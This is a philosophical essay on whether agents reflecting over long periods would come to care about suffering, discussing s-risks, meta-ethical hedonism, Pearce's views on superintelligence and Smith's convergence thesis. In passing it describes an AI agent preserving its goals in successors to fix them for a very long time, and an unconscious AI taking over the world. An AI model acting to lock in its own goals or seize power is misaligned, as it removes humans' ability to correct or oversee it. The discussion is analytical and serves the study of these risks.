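# Would Reflective Future Agents Come to Care About Suffering Whatever They Were First Taught?

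## The question and why it matters for acting early

Some people try to prevent suffering in the far future by getting people, institutions and AI systems to care about it now, in the hope that whoever holds power centuries from now will care about it too. Whether this early effort matters depends on how long reflection changes values. It adds little if every capable agent that thinks carefully for long enough comes to care about suffering anyway, and it may have no lasting effect if careful thought leads agents to other values. The question belongs partly to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are and whether any of them are true, and partly to forecasting.

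Suppose two civilisations have the same technology and equally good science. In the first, children learn that suffering is bad whoever undergoes it, and the law protects animals and any machine that might feel. People in the second think the suffering of outsiders is no concern of theirs. They farm animals in crowded sheds and would use feeling machines as mere tools. If both civilisations survive and spend a million years debating ethics with all the relevant facts, will they still disagree about whose suffering matters?

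Convergence means that agents with different starting values reach nearly the same values by reflecting, and many people expect it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what makes the future valuable and then bringing it about. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt this, but they are considering agreement precise enough to produce a nearly ideal future. Agreement that suffering matters a good deal might be easier to reach.

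### Astronomical suffering and the attempt to shape values

Worry about the scale of possible future suffering motivates early action. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor defined suffering risks, or s-risks, as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" here means large relative to the future suffering that one should expect and could influence. An s-risk need not involve extinction. Their example is an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. The unhappy beings would make up one in ten billion of that population, but they would number about a hundred trillion times as many as all the humans who have ever lived.

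Anthony DiGiovanni, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, sorts the possible causes of future suffering by intention. Suffering could be a side effect, for instance if a spacefaring civilisation ran its computations on minds that suffer, or simulated evolution in enough detail that the simulated animals felt pain. It could be deliberate, as with a sadistic ruler or AI systems that carry out threats against each other. Or it could arise naturally, as with wildlife on other planets that nobody helps. The nearest precedent is animal farming, where the suffering is a side effect. Farms killed at least ten billion land animals a year for meat in the decades after 1970, and about 70 billion a year by 2020, although hardly anyone involved wanted the animals to suffer.

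All of this is speculative, and DiGiovanni grants that the worst s-risks look much less likely than human extinction. One anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, guessed that the chance of building AI systems capable of suffering was 0.0001%, but added that if it happened, people might immediately cause many orders of magnitude more suffering than all factory farming ever has. Althaus and Gloor would object to reasoning from any one scenario, because many unlikely scenarios can together make it fairly likely that at least one occurs.

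Values matter because, according to the same Center on Long-Term Risk guide, an s-risk can occur by any of these routes only if the agents who hold most of the power are not motivated enough to prevent it. So an advocate who cannot predict which catastrophe is coming might still reduce the chance of all of them by changing what those agents want. Early influence means trying now to instil concern for suffering in the people, institutions or AI systems that will shape the future.

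Some of this work is moral argument, usually for suffering-focused views, which prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness or other goods. Some is technical, such as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda*, which describes experiments on how traits like sadism, spitefulness and punitiveness emerge in language models and how to steer models away from them. *A Case for Model Persona Research* (Warncke, Riché and Tan, 2025) gives the reasoning behind the agenda. AI companies also try to shape values, with broader aims. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the character the company wants its models to have.

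Acting now is worthwhile only if what it changes is contingent, meaning it could have gone the other way, and the change is persistent, meaning it won't be reversed later. DiGiovanni takes these two conditions from MacAskill and thinks AI might offer a way to meet both. An AI agent judges its plans by its current goals, which gives it a reason to keep those goals in its successors. The first system able to outcompete the others and protect its goals could fix them for a very long time.

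Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* considers an obvious objection, that competition between companies and the instructions of users may override whatever character the designers chose. Forethought replies that these pressures leave designers some freedom and themselves depend on what came earlier, since people form their expectations of AI from the first systems they use, and each generation of AI systems helps to build the next. This is a decent answer about the coming decades. It is a much weaker answer to the million-year question, because an AI system that keeps its character under these pressures could still reason its way out of it later.

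### Reflection, and whether it has anything to discover

Idealized reflection is thinking about one's values with full information, unlimited time and no reasoning errors. A woman who eats lobster because she believes lobsters feel nothing might stop if she knew everything about their nervous systems. An agent's extrapolated volition is what it would want at the end of such a process. The term comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) explained it with the example of a man called Fred. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so there is a clear sense in which he wants box B.

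The diamond case is easy because Fred's goal stays the same and only a fact changes. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and believes he is doing it to protect others, when his real motive is hatred. He also thinks that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder. That conclusion requires letting one of Fred's attitudes overrule another, and somebody has to decide which. The idealizing procedure is the particular way the reflection is set up, including what the thinker learns, in what order, and which changes to the thinker are allowed. Two reasonable procedures might give different answers.

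Whether the two civilisations have anything to discover depends on metaethics. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone wants or believes. If realism is right and suffering is bad, a society that unanimously approves of torturing stray dogs is mistaken, much as it would be if it believed that the Earth is flat. Moral anti-realism denies that such truths exist. Here it includes subjectivism, the view that moral truth depends on a person's own attitudes, though academic philosophers often classify subjectivism as a weak kind of realism. For a subjectivist, "torturing strays is bad" can be true for someone whose attitudes condemn it, perhaps after reflection, and false for a thoroughly consistent sadist.

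Whether moral realism is true is a separate question from whether reflective agents would converge. In *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Patrick Hassan calls a moral disagreement fundamental if it would persist among people who are rational, open to new evidence and fully informed about the non-moral facts. He notes that many philosophers have argued that such disagreements would show realism to be false. Even if they are right, realism could be true and agents could still act differently, because an agent can believe a moral truth without caring about it.

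Internalists think that sincerely judging something bad necessarily brings some motivation to avoid it, so anyone who really believes that stealing is wrong is at least a little more averse to stealing. Externalists think a person could sincerely believe this and be no more averse than before. Forethought argues that each view raises a problem for realists. If externalism is true, a whole society might learn the moral truth and not be moved to act on it. If internalism is true, people who like their lives as they are have a reason not to learn it, because it could motivate them to change. Under subjectivism, what is right for an agent is close to what the agent already wants, so motivation is less of a problem, but there is much less reason to expect different agents to reach the same moral views.

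### Four long-run results

Suppose someone could run the history of each civilisation a thousand times, with different accidents each time, and inspect the values at the end.

In the first possible result, nearly all two thousand runs end with agents who care about suffering. This is convergence on concern for suffering, and it makes early influence redundant for the end state, because the second civilisation comes to care about suffering without help. Early influence can still matter before then. If convergence takes ten thousand years, an advocate who shortens the wait prevents the suffering that would have occurred in the years saved, and a catastrophe in the meantime may be irreversible.

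Nearly all the runs might instead converge on values that are indifferent to suffering. Competition could cause this if agents that spend resources on kindness keep losing ground to agents that spend them on growth. Reflection could also cause it, for example if it led everyone to conclude that only knowledge matters. Early influence would then be futile, because the first civilisation would start out caring and predictably stop.

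Advocates of early influence rely on path dependence, which means that where a civilisation ends up depends predictably on its early values. Most runs from the first civilisation end in concern for suffering, and most runs from the second do not. The effect has to be predictable because if tiny differences at the start had huge but chaotic effects, the start would determine the outcome but nobody could use it to steer. If there is real path dependence, early influence is effective, though how much of it survives has to be calculated, and mistakes last too. DiGiovanni's guide mentions an OpenAI language model that, because of a bug, maximised exactly the outputs people had rated poorly. A comparable error in an AI system trained to care about suffering could make it far worse than one never trained to consider suffering.

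Lastly, the runs from both civilisations might produce the same mix of outcomes. Agents would end up caring about suffering in some runs and not in others, and the starting values wouldn't help predict which, so early influence would be erased. This could happen through value drift, a change in values over time that the earlier agents did not choose and would not endorse. Reflection alone could also cause it. Forethought describes moral reflection as at least partly a random walk. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may not be. Because people have done so little moral reflection so far, present-day agreement among humans is weak evidence of convergence. Yudkowsky uses the related term "spread" for cases where someone's extrapolated volition becomes unpredictable or random.

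A mixture is probably more likely than any pure case. For example, the two civilisations might both come to believe that suffering is bad, while the weight they give it still depends on where they started.

Which of these results is true also affects whether the same money and effort would be better spent elsewhere. MacAskill has argued that, given uncertainty about ethics, it is wise to protect humanity from extinction so that later generations can reflect and act on better moral views than ours. That advice looks excellent if the first result is true, and poor if the second is. DiGiovanni responds that futures with astronomical suffering tend to be ones in which ordinary human values no longer guide events, so survival alone does not preserve the option of acting well. Preventing extinction can also conflict with preventing suffering, because survival makes space settlement more likely,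 and settlers could both rescue suffering beings elsewhere and create new ones. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, weighs such risks together partly because measures against one may increase another.

### What reflection would conclude and what agents will do

Idealized reflection concerns what agents would want if they thought perfectly, but real agents may never do that thinking, or may do it and ignore the answer. Forethought expects advanced AI to let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years, from different starting points. Making reflection this easy will not automatically solve the problem. People may want only a restricted kind that takes their religion or their environmentalism as given, much as politicians pick advisers who already share their outlook. Others may decline to follow the result. Someone who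 suspects that countless years of ethical thought would leave them with no reason to favour their partner's interests over a stranger's would probably still buy their partner a birthday present.

Even a society that wanted to follow its best reflection might not manage it. Evolutionary pressures might decide its course without anyone choosing it, or a false but catchy idea might take hold and shut down further thought. Important decisions might also come too early. DiGiovanni worries especially about space settlement, because civilisations light years apart can hardly coordinate on any moral priority, including one they discover later.

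The redundancy claim, that early influence is unnecessary because agents will come to care about suffering anyway, therefore needs five things to be true of the agents who hold power:

1. They reflect openly, and let the results change what they value.
2. They judge suffering bad. A being that notices its own pain and draws no conclusion about value from it stops here.
3. They extend the judgement to everyone. The second civilisation already minds its own citizens' pain; it would have to start minding the pain of animals, strangers and feeling machines.
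4. They act on the judgement, which externalists think they might sincerely hold and still disregard.
5. They give it enough weight. Agents could pass every earlier step and still accept 10²⁵ miserable beings as a fair price for 10³⁵ happy ones.

The five steps can each look plausible even if it is doubtful that all of them hold. If each had a four-in-five chance of holding given the steps before it, all five would hold about one time in three. Advocates of early influence can't assume that it would make a difference in all the other cases, because a civilisation that never gets past the third step might have stopped there whatever it had been taught.

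## Whether feeling pain reveals that suffering is bad

Some moral realists think that being in pain shows you that pain is bad, much as looking at a ripe tomato shows you what red looks like. On their view, anyone who reflects clearly on the experience will notice this and needs almost no other evidence. Even a citizen of the second civilisation, who thinks the suffering of outsiders is nobody's concern, knows what pain feels like. So if these realists are right, agents who can feel pain will take the second of the five steps, judging suffering bad, whatever their teachers told them.

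The argument has two premises:

1. An agent in pain is directly aware of how the pain feels.
2. The pain's badness is part of how it feels.

If this argument is right, any agent that has felt pain and reflects clearly will know that suffering is bad. The broader view behind it is meta-ethical hedonism, which holds that direct experience of pleasure and pain gives special access to what is objectively good and bad. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, reports that versions of this view are quite common among moral realists with utilitarian sympathies, though few have defended it at length in print. Like most people, he is surer that agony is bad than that breaking promises is. Hedonists who claim special access go further and hold that the belief about agony comes from a source that isn't open to the usual doubts about moral knowledge. They usually also conclude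 that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, but convergence on concern for suffering doesn't depend on that.

The first premise is fairly safe. Odd lighting can make you wrong about whether a tomato is red, but it is hard to see how you could be wrong that it looks red to you. Philosophers call this kind of awareness direct acquaintance. Carlsmith lists some cases that critics raise against it. Someone expecting a burn may briefly mistake a cold touch for a hot one, and people tend to think their whole field of vision is sharp when the edges are blurry. But these mistakes are small or momentary, and nobody makes one about ten minutes of agony. Carlsmith grants the premise for the sake of argument and thinks the problem is with the second one.

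### Badness as something felt

The most sustained defence Carlsmith has seen of a view like this is Sharon Hewitt Rawlette's 2016 book *The Feeling of Value*. She had already set out its central claim, as Sharon Hewitt, in her doctoral dissertation, *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (Hewitt, 2008). Hewitt argues that toothache, grief, nausea and humiliation, which seem to have little in common, share a single felt quality, and that "badness" is the only accurate word for it. She calls felt qualities of this kind "normative qualia". Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, and "normative" means having to do with what is good, bad or required.

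She also claims that the concept of badness comes from pain. A child gets the concept from hurting, as it gets the concept of red from seeing red things, rather than first learning what "bad" means and then discovering that pain is an example. On this account, "agony is intrinsically bad" is true by virtue of the concepts involved, just as "bachelors are unmarried" is.

Hewitt argues that an objective morality can be based on feelings because felt badness doesn't depend on anyone's judgements about it. A monk's back pain can have this bad quality even if he believes the pain is good. Neil Sinhababu (2024) makes the same point in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*. Experiences are subjective in that they occur inside a mind, but facts about them can still be independent of anyone's attitude towards them.

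The classic objection is G. E. Moore's 1903 argument that no definition of "good" in terms of pleasure could be right. Someone who understands both words can still sensibly ask whether a certain pleasure is good, whereas nobody who understands "bachelor" can sensibly ask whether a certain bachelor is married. Hewitt replies that the question only seems open because people mix other questions into it. They may be asking whether the thing is good overall, including its effects. A patient who says that the nausea from chemotherapy isn't bad probably means that it comes with a cure. People also mistake the goodness or badness they associate with a feeling for a property of the feeling itself.

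This deals well with chemotherapy, but less well with someone who believes that a murderer's suffering is good in itself because the murderer deserves it. That person has already set the effects aside. He may be badly wrong, but he doesn't seem to be contradicting himself, as he would if he believed in married bachelors. Sinhababu is close to Hewitt on most of this but sides with Moore here. *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal* treats "famine is good" as the same kind of mistake as "Gandhi lived in Finland", which is false but makes sense. We would then need evidence to discover that badness is identical to displeasure, as we did to discover that water is H₂O.

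### Looking for a reliable source of moral belief

Near the end of the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women because they were insolent and slept with his mother's suitors. The poem's gods and heroes avenge much smaller offences, but nobody thinks the hangings worth avenging, and they are part of the happy ending. In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, Sinhababu uses this episode, along with slavery, genocide and the treatment of animals, to show how much people disagree about morality. When people disagree about an objective question, at least one side is wrong, so widespread disagreement means widespread error. The processes that produce most moral beliefs must therefore be unreliable. If we should keep only the beliefs that come from reliable processes, and no process in ethics is reliable, we should give up morality altogether.

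One objection is that people share the same basic morals and mostly disagree about the facts. Sinhababu thinks that moral views often shape beliefs about the facts. For example, people who feel justified in eating meat easily come to believe that the animals don't suffer much. He also doesn't think a few points of universal agreement would help the objection. If every culture teaches that people should provide for their elderly parents, a likely explanation is that parents do the teaching.

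Sinhababu does accept one source of moral belief, introspection on what experience is like. In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, he calls his case for it the Reliability Argument. If a process has produced a thousand beliefs and 954 of them are true, and you know nothing else about its next belief, you should give that belief a 95.4% chance of being true. Introspection has a good record on non-moral matters, such as whether your experiences of sound have volume. It also produces the beliefs that pleasure is good and displeasure is bad. No other source of moral belief has such a good record, since disagreement and evolutionary history count against the others. So displeasure is probably the only thing that is bad in itself. Sinhababu compares this method to Galileo's use of the telescope, which had proved reliable for distant objects on Earth before Galileo turned it on Jupiter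 and found moons.

The comparison with volume also shows a weakness in the argument. Introspection can detect volume because volume is a feature of how a sound seems to the listener. If "bad" only means "feels bad", introspection can detect that too, and nobody disputes it. But if "bad" means something more, for instance that anyone who could prevent the pain has a reason to, then introspection's reliability about volume isn't evidence that it is reliable about badness.

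Sinhababu expects this objection and meets it with another argument, the Universality Argument. He states it in terms of pleasure and goodness and treats displeasure and badness as the mirror image, which gives:

1. Something is bad if and only if it should displease every possible being that is capable of moral feelings.
2. A feeling is as it should be when it is accurate, just as seeing a triangle is accurate when there is a triangle there.
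3. The only thing about which displeasure is accurate for every such being is displeasure itself.

So displeasure is badness. The third premise depends on the idea that one thing can represent another by being like it. A good portrait looks like the sitter, "vroom" sounds like a car, and if you empathise accurately with a sad friend, you feel sad. Horror is unpleasant, like what famine victims feel, so horror is an accurate response to famine and delight is an inaccurate one. If a feeling were instead accurate about whatever normally causes it, aliens who normally felt delight at famines would be as accurate as we are, and no single morality would apply to everyone.

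This is ingenious, but Sinhababu chooses likeness as the standard largely because it yields a universal morality, and the anti-realist doubts that there is one. Likeness is also a strange standard for many feelings. Fear of a cliff edge seems accurate because the cliff is dangerous, not because the cliff resembles the fear. Sinhababu also relies on each argument to defend the other. He uses the Universality Argument's conclusion, that badness is identical to displeasure, to explain how introspection could detect moral badness. He uses the Reliability Argument's conclusion, that all other moral beliefs come from unreliable sources, to explain why only displeasure should count as bad. Two arguments can legitimately support each other like this if each is fairly plausible alone, but they give a reader who doubts both little reason to change their mind.

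### Feeling bad and being bad

Carlsmith thinks every version of meta-ethical hedonism has a gap of this kind, and he argues for this with a dilemma. He calls a fact natural if it is about how things are rather than how they ought to be, so facts about consciousness count as natural even if physics can't explain them. Moral realists then have to choose between non-naturalism, which holds that badness is something over and above the natural facts, and naturalism, which holds that badness just is some natural property.

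Suppose badness is a further property that goes with the feeling of pain. Then a person in pain is acquainted only with the feeling. If the further property went with eating bricks instead, pain would feel exactly the same and everyone would hold the same moral beliefs. Carlsmith imagines talking to a nihilist, someone who thinks that nothing is good or bad. The nihilist can agree that agony feels terrible and that nobody in agony is wrong about how it feels, and still ask what this has to do with the further property.

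A hedonist could answer that being acquainted with a pain means being acquainted with all its properties, including the moral ones. Carlsmith sees no reason to believe this. Looking at yellow acquaints you with its brightness because brightness is part of how yellow looks, but for a non-naturalist, badness is by definition not part of how pain feels. The hedonist can still claim that introspection gives us access to the moral facts, but then those facts must influence what people believe, which most non-naturalists deny. If moral facts do shape beliefs through introspection, aliens and superintelligent AI systems that feel pain should arrive at similar views about it. Agreement among many separately evolved species would be weak evidence for the hedonist's view, because evolution gives animals a strong dislike of pain whether or not there are any moral facts.

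Positing a special faculty raises another problem, because people with other moral views can appeal to it too. Carlsmith gives the example of Phoebe, a physicist who has made it as clear as she can that nobody may put her in an experience machine, a device that feeds its user pleasant illusions. Her neighbour Allan, a convinced hedonist, drugs her and puts her in one, where she has more pleasure and less pain than before. Another neighbour, Wendell, sees this and is sure that Allan has wronged her. If a faculty of intuition can reveal that pain is bad, it could as easily reveal that Allan acted wrongly. This is a bigger problem for hedonism than for convergence. Agents who saw both that pain was bad and that kidnapping was wrong would still have taken the second step, even if they went on to weigh suffering against many other things.

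If badness is instead a natural property, moral knowledge is much less mysterious, since people find out about natural properties all the time. But they need to know which property to look for. It might be the felt quality of pain, whatever property actually governs how people use the word "bad", or whatever a mature version of ordinary morality would condemn. You can't find out which of these is right by having a toothache. Carlsmith argues that Hewitt's theory depends entirely on its definition of badness. If Wendell asks why he should trust his belief about his headache and drop his belief about Phoebe, Hewitt can answer that he is directly acquainted with the badness of the headache. But he is directly acquainted only with how the headache feels, and this counts as acquaintance with its badness only if feeling bad and being bad are defined as the same thing. Hewitt's account of how children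 acquire the concept is a claim about psychology, and Wendell can't check it by looking inward. Even a correct account might not settle the matter, because children may learn a concept from something other than what it refers to, as when they learn about numbers by counting their fingers.

Hedonists have several replies. Carlsmith allows that Hewitt may not be trying to base everything on acquaintance. She can defend her definition by what it achieves, above all an account of moral knowledge that needs no mysterious faculty. Sinhababu argues similarly from the history of chemistry. Alchemists could have complained that it was absurd to identify water with a combination of two gases, but chemists accepted the identification because it explained so much. That is a fair way to defend an identity, but H₂O explains things everyone could already observe, such as why water is liquid at room temperature.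 Sinhababu's theory is supposed to explain, for example, why all possible beings should feel horror at poverty and factory farms, and whether they all should is what is in dispute.

Another hedonist, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, denies privileging pleasure and pain over other values. On this view, people refuse the machine because they expect more pleasure from living in the truth or more pain from committing themselves to a lie, so their other values were about pleasure and pain all along. This doesn't fit Wendell's description of his reaction, which is about Phoebe's refusal and not about anybody's pleasure. He could be wrong about his own mind, but then introspection is less trustworthy than the hedonist needs it to be.

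Carlsmith also offers realists an analogy with consciousness. Many people believe that consciousness is not physical and that they say "I am conscious" because they are. They already accept an unexplained connection between a non-physical fact and physical speech. Perhaps a similar connection links moral facts to moral beliefs. Carlsmith calls this the mystery view and treats it as the main alternative to his own leaning towards naturalism or anti-realism. But this view would allow for moral knowledge in general, perhaps alongside mathematical knowledge, and gives no special standing to beliefs about pain.

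The dilemma seems to refute the claim that feeling pain proves that pain is objectively bad. It is not an argument that suffering isn't bad, and nearly everyone who reflects may still come to think that it is.

### From unwelcome pain to a duty to minimise it

Lukas Gloor, whose work on s-risks with David Althaus is described in the previous section, thinks the hedonist argument can seem stronger than it is because "pleasure is good" can express two different claims. The first is that, other things equal, pleasure is unobjectionable and often something people come to want. Hardly anyone denies this, partly because it is so vague. The second is that everyone ought to try to maximise pleasure, so that more is always better and failing to value some pleasure is a mistake. For pain, the corresponding claims are that it is unwelcome, other things equal, and that everyone ought to try to minimise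 it.

Introspection can support the claim that pain is unwelcome, but the claim that we should minimise suffering covers how to act in every part of life, and it is hard to see how a feeling could contain that. Gloor offers himself as a counterexample in the case of pleasure. If only his own life were at stake, he would choose a short, easy life over working hard to live happily for millions of years. He doesn't think this is because pleasure feels different to him. He suspects that hedonists mistake their attitude to a feeling for part of the feeling. He also suspects that many of them already believe a single morality is right for everyone, and that a simple theory about pleasure appeals to them because it looks like the best candidate.

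A hedonist can say that Gloor is mistaken about his own life, but many careful philosophers reject hedonism, and the hedonist must explain how they all went wrong while introspecting on the same kinds of feelings. This is especially awkward for Sinhababu, whose case starts from the premise that widespread disagreement is a sign of unreliable methods. He can answer that introspection is reliable and that the disagreement comes from everything else people bring to the question. That might be so, but people would then need some way other than introspection to tell which of their beliefs came from it.

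Gloor's and Phoebe's examples are both about pleasure, and cases about pain seem different. Most people can see why someone might refuse a machine that offers a perfect but unreal life, and those who object to it talk about truth, love or autonomy. One of Gloor's hedonist critics suggested a machine that instead gives its occupants years of unbearable torment. The occupants would hardly care that their surroundings were fake, and anyone objecting to the machine need only point to the pain. Someone who turns down an extra pleasure just seems uninterested in it, but if someone claims to be indifferent to their own agony, we wonder whether they are in agony at all.

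The case that pain is bad looks stronger than the case that pleasure is good, but not because of the arguments about acquaintance. Hewitt treats the felt qualities of good and bad experience in parallel, and Sinhababu says that both of his arguments support the two conclusions equally. Carlsmith's objections also apply equally to both conclusions. He grants that convictions about pain are stronger, but asks where they come from. The claim about pain gets its extra support from the ordinary evidence of what people say about cases, which realists and anti-realists can both use.

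Feeling pain is also a limited guide to how suffering compares with pleasure. David Pearce, a British philosopher who campaigns to abolish suffering through biotechnology, is a negative utilitarian who thinks happiness matters only as a tiebreaker between outcomes with equal suffering. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), an interview, he says that the worst suffering seems to him far worse than the best pleasure is good, but he warns against relying too much on that impression. He notes that rats that have not eaten for days won't cross an electrified grid to reach food, but will cross it to stimulate the reward system in their own brains. This suggests that an intense enough pleasure can outweigh a painful shock, at least in its effect on a rat's behavior, but it doesn't show that any pleasure could outweigh agony.

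The modest claim may take agents a fair part of the way to convergence, and it doesn't depend on moral facts. Pain works largely by making an animal want it to stop, and reflection doesn't usually give the animal a reason to want it to continue. Some pain is an exception, as when a widow would refuse a pill that ended her grief, but most beings that evolved to feel pain would probably still count it against an outcome, other things being equal. However, the modest claim directly supports only each agent's objection to its own pain. Extending that objection to the pain of others requires a separate argument.

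### Minds that have never felt pain

All of this assumes an agent that can suffer, and the agents who hold power in the far future may be unable to. David Pearce (2019) takes the boldest view of such agents in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, an excerpt from his chapter *The Biointelligence Explosion*. He accepts that intelligence and kindness look separate, since sociopaths can score highly on IQ tests and know that their victims suffer, but he thinks the tests measure too little. A mind can represent how another mind works without representing what the other mind feels, and Pearce thinks such a mind has missed part of the natural world.

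He therefore describes a "full-spectrum" superintelligence that understands every point of view from the inside. His model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people who see someone else being touched feel the touch themselves. Pearce argues that a being with a perfected version of it would feel your pain as its own and so could not wantonly hurt you, which would make indifference to suffering always a form of ignorance. One reader of the excerpt, Gordon Worley, objected that this generalizes too much from human beings. He said that people understand others partly through the same mental processes they use to understand themselves, and that a superintelligence might understand others without empathy.

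Yudkowsky made a similar objection in 2013, arguing with Pearce in the comments below *Decision Theory FAQ* (crazy88, 2013). His example was a machine that always takes whichever action it expects to produce the most paperclips. Such a machine could model a human brain in full detail and predict everything a person in agony would do and say, including any philosophy papers they later wrote about how indescribable the agony was. Nothing about pain would surprise it, and it would still choose its actions by counting paperclips. Pearce can say that the machine doesn't truly understand agony, because agony doesn't motivate it. But Yudkowsky pointed out that, by the same standard, no human truly understands a conscious paperclip maximiser, because anyone who did would feel compelled to make paperclips.

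The two are partly using "understand" in different senses. If understanding agony means undergoing it, including the desperate wish for it to stop, then Pearce is right that a mind can't be wholly indifferent to agony while understanding it. But a powerful agent doesn't have to understand agony in that sense, and it can predict and control people without doing so. The site's author, replying to Worley, accepted that an unconscious AI could take over the world, and argued only that it would lack full-spectrum intelligence. This concedes a lot if the question is who will hold power and what they will care about.

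Pearce's views about computers make the concession larger. He believes that digital computers can never have unified conscious minds because only certain quantum processes can bind separate bits of experience into one. He acknowledges that this is a minority position and thinks a physics experiment could refute it. If it is correct, no AI system running on ordinary hardware will ever have the experience that is supposed to reveal that suffering is bad. In his conversation with Joy, he says that insentient machines cannot have this knowledge and could fill the world with bliss or misery without any idea of what they were doing. He presents his belief in objective value as running counter to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, but he seems to accept something very close to that thesis for machines that feel nothing.

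Sinhababu's theory has a similar gap. He thinks people without feelings such as hope and guilt would find goodness and rightness as hard to grasp as yellow is for someone who has never seen it. His Universality Argument covers every possible being that has pleasant or unpleasant feelings and takes those feelings to represent something real. An AI system that felt nothing would not be such a being, so even if the argument succeeds, it has no bearing on how that system should respond to suffering.

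An unfeeling agent could still learn about suffering from others. Sinhababu counts this as a dependent way of forming moral beliefs, meaning that it is reliable only if the people one learns from are right. An AI system trained on human writing would encounter a great many reports that pain is terrible. It would also encounter the *Odyssey*, with its happy ending, and would have no pain of its own to check these against. So if the hedonist account of moral knowledge is correct, early influence matters more for unfeeling agents than for agents that can suffer, because unfeeling agents can rely only on what others told them.

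The same problem could affect beings that do have feelings. Pearce hopes that our descendants will change their biology until suffering is physically impossible for them and, eventually, inconceivable. By the hedonist's account, they would then lack the experience that teaches anyone what badness is. If they later found suffering animals on another planet, or had to decide whether a new kind of machine was in pain, they would have to rely on their ancestors' testimony that suffering should be prevented.

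## Whether full rationality requires concern for everyone's suffering

An agent that has never felt pain can't learn from its own pain that suffering is bad, but some philosophers think it could learn this by reasoning alone. They consider indifference to suffering a failure of rationality, a little like wanting to be cured but refusing the only medicine that works. If they are right, idealized reflection would remove this indifference from any agent, whatever it could feel and whatever it was taught.

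Few philosophers defend every part of the claim that full rationality requires concern for everyone's suffering. Michael Smith argued that fully rational agents would come to want the same things, but said little about what those things are. Derek Parfit argued that everyone has a reason to avoid their own agony. Thomas Nagel and others tried to show that, if so, everyone also has a reason to prevent other people's agony.

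### Smith's claim that rational desires converge

Smith's book *The Moral Problem* (1994) starts from three claims that each look right but seem to conflict. Someone who judges that it is right to give to famine relief seems to express a belief about an objective matter. The judgement also seems to bring some motivation to give, as internalists think. But David Hume argued that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire.

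Smith's solution was that a belief about what is desirable is a belief about what you would want if you were fully rational. If you believe that a fully rational version of you would want to give, and you don't want to, your attitudes conflict, and a rational person tends to resolve the conflict by coming to want to give. This explains how such a belief can motivate. Objectivity is harder to explain, because fully rational people might want different things, and then "desirable" would mean different things when you and your neighbour said it. So Smith added that a desire shows something is desirable only if all fully rational agents would share it.

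Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, explains the condition as an attempt to exclude arbitrary desires. Truth keeps beliefs from being arbitrary, but desires are neither true nor false, and a person's desires can be general, coherent and unified yet still idiosyncratic. Agreement among all rational agents was supposed to provide the missing constraint on desires.

Smith took most of his account of full rationality from Bernard Williams. A fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes vividly imagining the options. Smith also required that the agent not be depressed or apathetic, and that it try to make its desires into a coherent and justified whole. None of these conditions refers to suffering. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, points out that this is why it is interesting to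 claim that fully rational agents' desires would converge. Anyone can guarantee convergence by refusing to call agents rational until they reach the approved conclusions, but that wouldn't show whether agents who merely reason well would converge.

Sobel argues that Smith justified neither of his two main theses, that reasons require convergence and that convergence is likely. Part of the difficulty is defining convergence. Two people might converge by wanting the same state of the world, as when you and I both want you to have the larger slice of cake. They might also converge by having desires they would describe in the same words, as when each of us wants "the larger slice for myself". Smith meant the second kind. Sobel's simplest example of it is a world in which every fully rational agent wants only their own pleasure. He uses the example only to explain the idea, but it shows that agents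 could converge as Smith predicted and be completely indifferent to each other's suffering.

Smith treats a person's tastes as part of their circumstances, in reply to the objection that no amount of information will make everyone prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. He prefers beer, but he can agree that someone who prefers wine has a reason to go to the good wine bar, and that he would too if he preferred wine. Sobel thinks this reply is a real achievement but covers only some preferences. He borrows a distinction from Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but would be willing to eat it if he came to like it, whereas he doesn't want to be cruel even if he would enjoy it. Gibbard calls the second kind of preference an ideal. To converge fully, rational agents would have to agree on which of their preferences are ideals and share all of those ideals, including personal ones, such as always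 dressing fashionably, that people who hold them may not expect of anyone else.

Most people who care about the suffering of strangers regard that concern as an ideal, and would not want to be indifferent even if indifference were comfortable. A citizen of the second civilisation could see it as a taste, reasonable for people who happen to have it. Smith's conditions do not obviously show that either view results from bad reasoning.

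Sobel also argues that there could be reasons without convergence. If two people disagree about whether Anna has a reason to change jobs, they can be disagreeing about what Anna would want after deliberating well, and one of them can be wrong even if someone else would want something different. And a preference for chocolate that you could rationally have lacked still seems a good reason to choose chocolate. On Smith's account, an agent who followed his procedure flawlessly and then learned that other rational agents had ended up with different desires would have no reason to do anything at all, which is hard to believe. Lenman argues similarly in *Michael Smith and the Daleks* that people's moral commitments don't presuppose that all rational agents must come to accept them.

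The argument that reasons require convergence isn't evidence that convergence will happen. If rational agents wouldn't converge, the argument implies that there are no reasons. Smith was optimistic about convergence on separate grounds. According to Hassan, he thought moral debate had tended to produce agreement and would probably continue to do so. That is much weaker evidence about every possible rational agent than about human beings, who start with much the same attitudes.

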